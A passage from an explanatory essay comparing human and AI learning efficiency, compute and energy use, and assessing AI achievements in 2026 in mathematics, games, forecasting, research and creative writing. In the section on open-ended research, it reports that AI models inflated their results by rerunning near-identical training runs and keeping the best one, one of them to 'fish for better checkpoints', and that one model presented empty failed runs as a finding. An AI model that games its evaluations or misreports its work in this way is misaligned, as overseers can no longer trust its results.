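| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | about the same |

On this measure, people learn with less computation than the model unless a brain performs more than about 10^17 FLOP/s. The two totals aren't fully comparable, though, because the brain's includes everything it did in 30 years, such as walking and seeing, as well as learning, while the model's leaves out the experiments and failed runs that came before the final one.

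Training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, took nearly as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 2 wrote fluently but was much worse at reasoning than an educated adult. Either the brain performs more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or it gets more out of each operation.

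### Counting words

Mordecki gives no source for the estimate that a person hears or reads 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. Over 20 years, 10^8 words is 14,000 a day, or about an hour and a half of speech at 150 words a minute, and 10^9 words is 137,000 a day, or about 15 hours. Only a very heavy reader could get near the higher figure, so most people are probably closer to the lower one. By this estimate, a model trained on 10^13 tokens has processed 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person.

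Models use some of that text to learn things no single person knows. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 57,000 years to read 10^13 tokens. A model trained on that much text can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about the law of many countries. A fairer comparison would count only the text a machine needs to learn what one person knows.

The brain also seems to do 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per word as a language model does per token. Dividing the brain's 10^24 FLOP by 10^8 to 10^9 words gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per word, while a 10^26 FLOP training run on 10^13 tokens gives 10^13 FLOP per token. Much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with words, but the brain may need less data partly because it does more computation on that data.

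### Models on a child's diet

Since 2023, language researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge to test how well a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. The main tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that contestants may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on FLOP. Edman and Fraser's model, which won the 10-million-word track in 2025, learned by guessing hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

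In the first year, the organisers reported that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. One of the main tests uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. So a hundred million words is apparently enough for a machine to learn a good deal of English grammar without any special knowledge of language built in.

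But grammar is a small part of what a child learns. No BabyLM model can plan a birthday party or explain why a friend is upset. The text the models were trained on also only partly resembled the language a child encounters. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) estimates that 39% of the text in the first year's collections was developmentally plausible. The rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The contest has since become stricter about how closely models resemble people. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes 2026 tests that compare a model's difficulty with each word to human reading times, and compare the order in which it learns words to the order in which children learn them.

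The contest is unfair to machines in how much computation they use. A model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times uses about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP in the brain estimate. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more FLOP tended to score higher. Nobody has yet shown what a model could learn from 10^8 words with as much computation as a brain uses. Making the model bigger won't answer that alone, because a large model that rereads a small text many times starts to memorise it.

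### Do the senses make up the difference?

People who doubt that brains are such economical learners often reply that words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. The optic nerve carries at most about 10^8 bits per second. Sixteen waking hours a day for 20 years is 4.2 × 10^8 seconds, so the most it could deliver by adulthood is

10^8 bits/s × 4.2 × 10^8 s ≈ 4 × 10^16 bits

Lloyd and Reilly estimate that large language models are trained on 10^14 to 10^15 bits of data. By that estimate, a young adult has received 40 to 400 times as much data as a model, and the human advantage disappears.

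But most of those bits are redundant. A kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next, while a page of text keeps adding new information. People blind from birth are better evidence, because they miss nearly all of those 4 × 10^16 bits and still learn to speak, reason and do mathematics. Hearing and touch matter a great deal, but they bring in much less data than sight, so the volume of sensory data cannot be the main reason people need so few words.

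BabyLM also offers some weak evidence on this. It has included a track in which models learn from images as well as text, and in 2024 no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baseline models. The evidence is weak because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for growing up in the world. A child can also drop a cup to see what happens, and may learn more by choosing what to look at next than by seeing a great deal.

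### Evolution as training

The other common reply is that a baby doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already done much of the learning. Ajeya Cotra tried to put a number on this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which considered how much computing it might take to train a transformative AI. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, that the average one performed 10^4 FLOP/s (most were about as simple as tiny worms), and that this went on for a billion years, or very roughly 10^16 seconds:

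10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

All the AI chips now running, which together perform roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would take 40 billion years to do that, about three times the age of the universe.

The estimate depends mostly on which events one counts as training. Lloyd and Reilly count every chemical reaction with a biological function in every living thing, including bacteria and grass. If one instead counted only our own ancestors, one at a time, over the past two million years, the total would be 6 × 10^28 FLOP, even if each of them had had a modern brain.

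| What counts as training | Operations |
|---|---|
| One line of ancestors with modern brains, two million years | 6 × 10^28 |
| The nervous systems of all animals (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Chemical reactions in all living things (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^50 to 10^52 |

Each of these estimates is partly right. Counting one line of ancestors leaves out all the animals that died without descendants, even though natural selection depends on such deaths. Counting every animal includes vast numbers of worms whose lives had no bearing on human intelligence. Cotra's figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which rerunning evolution on a computer would require.

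Lloyd and Reilly compare their total number of operations with the number of bits in a language model's training data, but these are different quantities. The comparable figure for training the model is around 10^26 operations.

Evolution cannot pass on most of a baby's synaptic weights, because the genome is too small to hold them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold about 60 terabytes, roughly 80,000 times as much. A baby instead inherits rules for wiring a brain and for learning, which are closer to a model's design and training program than to its trained parameters.

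Those rules may be extremely good, which would explain why a child needs few examples. The child still has a real advantage, since it learns from fewer words than the machine. If we count evolution as part of human learning, we should count it as part of the machine's too, because evolved people designed the machine and wrote its training text. Whatever makes people such quick learners fits in a genome that takes up less space than a film, so there may be a short program that does the same job.

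### Better algorithms and fewer words

Engineers have been improving training methods quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F and the quality of its algorithms b:

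C = k log F + b

Ho and colleagues estimated k, which sets how much extra computation helps, by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, and got k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed C fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The least certain part of this calculation is k, because they had only three families of models to estimate it from, and the resulting estimates of yearly improvement ranged from none to 50-fold.

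Other studies measure slightly different things and get very different rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, including the later stages of training, and finds that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold each year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a fall of only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years, while at 1.6-fold a year that reduction would take nearly ten years.

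Researchers disagree even about whether algorithms or computation matter more. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for Anthropic's results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits mainly computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier, while algorithmic improvements common to all developers added a factor of 7.5. Both could be right, since the paper came out before most of the 2026 Claude models. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need for the same capability, so Anthropic may be unusually efficient.

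These estimates share a more serious drawback for a comparison with people. They measure computation saved, and a method can save computation by using *more* data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Developers once followed a rule, from a 2020 paper led by Kaplan, that favoured adding parameters over adding text. Later work showed that they should increase both equally, and the switch made large training runs more efficient while training each model on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so leading developers have not been using less text.

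Many of the gains also shrink at small scale, so a method that works well on trillions of words may do little for a model trained on only a hundred million. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual improvements removed and combined their results with those of other studies, but could account for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of computation.

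*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict a fixed sample of text from the company's codebase. Since February 2026, the error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. This could be due to better algorithms, more computation or more suitable data, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

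Models are also learning more from practice. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Practice reduces a model's need for new human text, somewhat as it does for a person, though the model may need a great many attempts.

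### The energy to train a person

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the energy that AI uses by saying "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, singles out. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so the food for 20 years of growing up contains

100 W × 20 years ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

The brain's share, at 20 watts, is 3.5 megawatt-hours.

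Few developers publish enough to calculate the energy of a training run, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. At that power, the chips would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling, as much energy as about 1,230 people get from food in 20 years. The run used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same hardware would take 57 gigawatt-hours.

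So Altman's remark is true, but it does not help much in comparing one person with one model. The machine looks better if we count all the energy people use, not just their food. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person, or 438 megawatt-hours over 20 years, so Meta's run used as much energy as 49 people do in that time. But the energy that heats a child's bedroom is not really used for training. Parents also don't raise children to obtain trained brains, and the children would need to eat even if machines did all the work, so AI's electricity is used in addition to that food.

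The comparison changes completely once the owner copies the model. If training takes energy T, the owner runs N copies, and each copy uses energy R while it works, then the energy per copy is

T/N + R

If the energy used to train Llama 3.1 is divided among 1,230 copies of the model, each copy's share equals the energy in the food one person eats in about 20 years. With a million copies, each share is 22 kilowatt-hours, about the energy in nine days of a person's food.

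R does not shrink as the number of copies grows. A machine that draws a kilowatt uses 17.5 megawatt-hours in two years, as much as the person's whole upbringing, and continues to draw power after that. Developers also replace models after a year or so, while a person may work for 40 years, but with a million copies even frequent retraining adds little to the energy used per copy. For a widely used model, most of the energy therefore goes to running it, which Altman's comparison with training a person leaves out.

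### Where people still learn better

Copies of a model also share what it learned from reading 10^13 tokens, but copying cannot produce tokens that don't exist. There are trillions of words about popular programming languages and perhaps a few thousand about how one factory keeps an old machine going. A new employee can learn how to keep that machine going from a colleague in a week. Sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, therefore matters more than the total number of words read over a lifetime might suggest.

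People learn from fewer words than language models do, and this is probably the clearest advantage they still have in learning. The gap does not depend on an assumption about how much a brain computes, and neither sensory input nor evolution fully accounts for it. People's advantage in FLOP disappears if a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, and their advantage in training energy disappears if a model's training energy is divided among enough copies.

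The size of the gap is less clear once a model has been trained. An adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes relies on decades of earlier learning, and a trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Comparing the adult with an untrained model therefore exaggerates the human lead. But today's models are weak at continual learning, so they usually lose what they pick up this way when the conversation ends.

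The best sign that the gap was closing would be if a model trained from scratch on no more than 10^9 words, plus the sort of sights and sounds a child gets, did about as well as an ordinary adult on a wide range of tasks, not just grammar tests. Another sign would be if a trained model could join an unfamiliar workplace, learn the job from as few examples as a new employee, and still know it a month later. If developers published how many tokens they trained each model on, researchers could also repeat the analysis by Ho and colleagues for data and see whether the number of words needed for a given capability is falling.

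Such results would need careful checking for training data that came indirectly from another model. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) mentions a BabyLM track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. The small model may see only as many words as a child does, but if the larger model was trained on trillions, the small model benefits from those too.

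## Whether more computation yields better intellectual and creative work

More computation may not allow more or better thinking, though every comparison so far has assumed that it does. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold yearly growth in effective compute brings slow, steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold each year. They allow for either extreme or anything in between.

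Finished work is better evidence than operation counts, and 2026 produced a lot of it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Machines have done best in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

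The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

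The result is correct, although nobody yet understands it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not publish. Quanta also reports that Alpöge's own expertise played a major part in the repeated attempts that moved closer to the result.

OpenAI's models needed much less help with the results it released on 6 October, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372. The papers fully solve 63% of these and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

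One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so almost certainly can't be done quickly. Another paper shows that L = BPL, which means that random coin tosses don't let a computer with very little memory solve more problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year.

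Raw computing power should help most in searching huge numbers of cases for counterexamples. Such searches probably don't explain most of OpenAI's 372 results, because only 21% are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the proof introduces a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her calling it "some alien craziness". She also could not read the paper without AI help.

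Other proofs draw more on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two largely unrelated problems, and Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said of the Riemann proof that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". No human number theorist can readily recall all of that work. Some of the machine's lead may therefore come from the breadth of its training data rather than from more computation on any one problem.

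Counting the open problems that machines solve favors machines in one respect, because a problem is open only if people have failed to solve it. The count leaves out the far larger number of problems that people solved first. OpenAI's model also produced nothing worth releasing on about 3,600 of the problems it tried. Still, people had worked on some of these problems for decades, so the comparison is a demanding one.

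### Unfamiliar games and forecasts

A machine could do well in mathematics by drawing on a vast literature. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to remove that advantage. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer actions compared with people.

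At the launch, people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% by November. Another Mowshowitz post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

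The setup matters because it determines what the model can remember. The official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when testers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while writing only a sixth as many tokens. The model used more FLOP under the official setup despite scoring lower, apparently because it spent most of its computation repeating reasoning it had already done.

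Forecasting is further from a formal game. The forecasting platform Metaculus pitted ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

### Open-ended research

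Machines do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access. It had to think of a method, program it, run it, interpret the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

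Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, while Owen and Bye say only that it failed to improve performance.

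Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, so luck made a useless change look helpful. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched the original paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 began to build it and stopped after some discouraging experiments.

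This test is harsh in the opposite way to the list of open problems, because Epoch AI chose a human success and researchers publish few of their failures. Most human researchers, given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something as good, would probably fail too. The test shows that these models could not replace that paper's researchers, but it doesn't show how the models compare with an average researcher. The false reporting is more worrying, because someone has to check everything such a model submits.

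Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested, a mistake that a competent research assistant would surely have noticed. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, drew a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while a human designer drew a simple one.

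*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

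If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in a few weeks. The tests also leave out some of what machines can do, because Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. People still lead on these tests, but their lead is shrinking quickly. Computing power alone has not removed it, since the same generation of models still trailed people here while solving famous problems in mathematics.

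### Creative work

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One of the simplest, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as unlike each other as possible. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in ordinary text, and compares the first seven valid words in pairs:

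score = (100 / 21) × Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between two words' lists of numbers, and the sum covers all 21 pairs. The angle between "cat" and "dog" is small, so the pair adds little to the score, while "cat" and "thermodynamics" add more.

In the largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gave this task to several language models and compared their scores with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. On average, people also wrote better haiku, film synopses and very short stories.

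GPT-4's answers were less varied than people's. It put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Developers can change a setting to make a model choose words more randomly, and doing so raised GPT-4's score above those of roughly 70% of people. So some of its apparent lack of creativity came from that setting rather than from a shortage of computation.

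A random word generator would do well on this test, which is an obvious weakness. Writing judged by readers is closer to what most people mean by creative work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked writers from leading creative writing programmes and three AI systems to imitate 50 prize-winning authors. When the systems were given only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works, which typically cost about $81 per author. After that, the experts preferred the machine's version, both for its resemblance to the author and for the quality of the writing.

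An extra $81 of training buys very little computation, so the model had lacked the right data rather than computation. The result is limited, though, because imitating an author for a few hundred words is easier than having something new to say for three hundred pages, and a person had to create the style first.

Sameness is a problem even when people use AI only for ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% more novel when the writers could see five AI ideas. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories written with AI ideas were about 10% more similar to one another than those written without them.

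Running a language model for longer mostly produced repeats in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), for which Si, Yang and Hashimoto generated 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. Human experts still rated the best AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea that came from either a person or a machine. Once reviewers could see the results, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

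All of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old, and scores for commissioned work have risen sharply since. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges find an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and product design. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In most cases, a client would still get better work from a professional.

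It is harder to say whether recent models are less repetitive. If they are not, people keep an advantage as a group even where a model outperforms the average person, because each person draws on a different life. If a million copies of one model wrote the world's stories, the stories could be better on average but less varied.

### Paying for longer thought

A trained model can use more computation on a harder question by writing out intermediate steps. It performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so a model that answers immediately does very little computation first. Writing out steps adds computation and stores partial results in the text. The model can then detect a mistake and start again.

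It can also make many separate attempts. If each has a probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 500. If the chance per attempt is zero because the model lacks some necessary idea, more attempts won't help.

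In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of problems from an American mathematics competition with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a second program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a later model, o3, with two very different amounts of computation on the original ARC-AGI test, which consists of visual puzzles.

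Prime Intellect, an AI company, has followed AI agents for days at a time as they tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in a day, closing 41% of the gap, and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82%.

| Model and task | Increase in computation | Score before | Score after |
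|---|---|---|---|
| o1, competition mathematics | 64-fold | 74% | 83% |
| o1, competition mathematics | 1,000-fold | 74% | 93% |
| o3, visual puzzles | 172-fold | 76% | 88% |
| Fable 5, share of gap to human record | 8.7 times as long | 41% | 82% |

In the first three rows, each doubling of computation adds one and a half to two percentage points, though some of the gain in the second row comes from a better way of choosing among the answers. Fable 5 did better, but its progress also slowed. At its first day's pace, it would have equalled the human record in two and a half days, but it had not done so after more than eight. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The winning methods combined ideas similar to those already in the literature.

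These are steeply diminishing returns, but they look less discouraging given how fast prices are falling. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Spending ten times as much on a question today therefore buys roughly what the ordinary price will buy in about a year. For many questions, spending more brings no improvement. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

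The benefit of more computation also depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. In mathematics, a thousand failed proofs do no harm if the proof checker Lean rejects them all and accepts the one that works. In Epoch AI's training experiment, the only check was a noisy score, and with such a check, keeping the best of more runs makes mistakes more convincing. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation σ, the best of 10 runs of a useless method will look about 1.5σ better than it is, and the best of 100 about 2.5σ.

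This probably explains much of the difference between the results in mathematics and those in Epoch AI's research tests. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examines papers by AI agents, likewise concludes that computation is not the bottleneck, and warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone. A person who can tell when an experiment has gone wrong is still as useful as a lot of extra GPU time.

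### What an answer costs

An ordinary chatbot answer takes very little energy. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, collects three estimates: 0.34 watt-hours from Sam Altman for ChatGPT, 0.24 from Google for its median Gemini text prompt, and about 0.3 from Epoch AI for a typical answer from GPT-4o. Taking the last of these,

0.3 Wh × 3,600 J/Wh = 1,080 J

1,080 J ÷ 20 W = 54 s

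A 20-watt brain uses as much energy in 54 seconds as a computer uses to write a typical answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words. At 300 words an hour, a reasonable pace for careful prose, a person would take 75 minutes to write the same amount, and their brain would use 83 times as much energy as the computer. Reading the answer aloud takes two and a half minutes, so even the reader's brain uses more energy than the computer used to write it.

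That energy figure leaves out training, which adds little per answer for a widely used model. It also assumes a busy data centre, which can process many conversations together. A desktop computer serving one person can't do that, so Adolf calculates that even with a much smaller model it would use up to 2 watt-hours for an answer of the same length, as much energy as a brain uses in six minutes.

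Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for emissions in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*. At 300 words an hour, a writer takes 50 minutes to write a 250-word page. They assigned that page 50 minutes' worth of the writer's total annual emissions, or about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide for an American and 180 for someone in India. An AI system emitted one or two grams for the same page. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

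Critics rightly object that writers go on eating and heating their homes whether or not they write, so giving the page to a machine saves almost none of those emissions. Altman's remark about the energy it takes to train a human has the same flaw. A fairer comparison counts only the emissions that writing adds. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that a laptop emits about 27 grams over those 50 minutes, still more than ten times the AI's figure. But someone has to sit at a computer to instruct the AI and correct its work, which narrows the difference. And if pages become almost free, people will presumably ask for many more.

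Difficult tasks cost far more than a chatbot answer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is about $35 an hour, close to an average American wage. Whether it is good value depends on what a person would have done in those 45 minutes, which on hard technical questions is often nothing useful.

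OpenAI's mathematical results cost less to produce than one might expect. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. The table converts the token counts into energy at the chatbot's rate of about 2.2 joules per token. The last row includes the failed attempts, nearly ten for every success, on the assumption that each used as much energy as a successful one.

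| Task | Energy | Time for which it would power a 20 W brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 0.3 Wh | 54 seconds |
| One attempt at an open problem | 0.6 to 12 kWh | 30 hours to 25 days |
| One open problem solved | 6.5 to 130 kWh | 2 weeks to 9 months |

A larger model could easily use ten times as much energy per token, which would raise the top figure to what one brain uses in seven or eight years. The hardest results take even more energy. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues infer that the result needed far more than the usual three hours of computing. But many mathematicians had each spent years on the best-known of these problems, so the energy used by the machine and by the people is at least in the same range.

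The energy-barrier argument would not have led us to expect this. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, a machine that thinks as well as a person uses 7.8 × 10^13 joules for every second of human thought. At that rate, 130 kilowatt-hours would power six millionths of a second of thought. If each token used ten times more energy, the total would power 60 millionths of a second.

The near tie in forecasting and the freelance work, where agents have to satisfy a client's brief for a building or an animation, are harder for Stiefel and Coggan to explain away than mathematics, which they could call a narrow and formal game like chess. They could more fairly argue that no current system has the full range of a competent person's abilities, and Epoch AI's tests of its own work support this. But the errors in those tests, such as mistaking a badly chosen limit for a discovery, don't seem to come from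 a lack of computing power.
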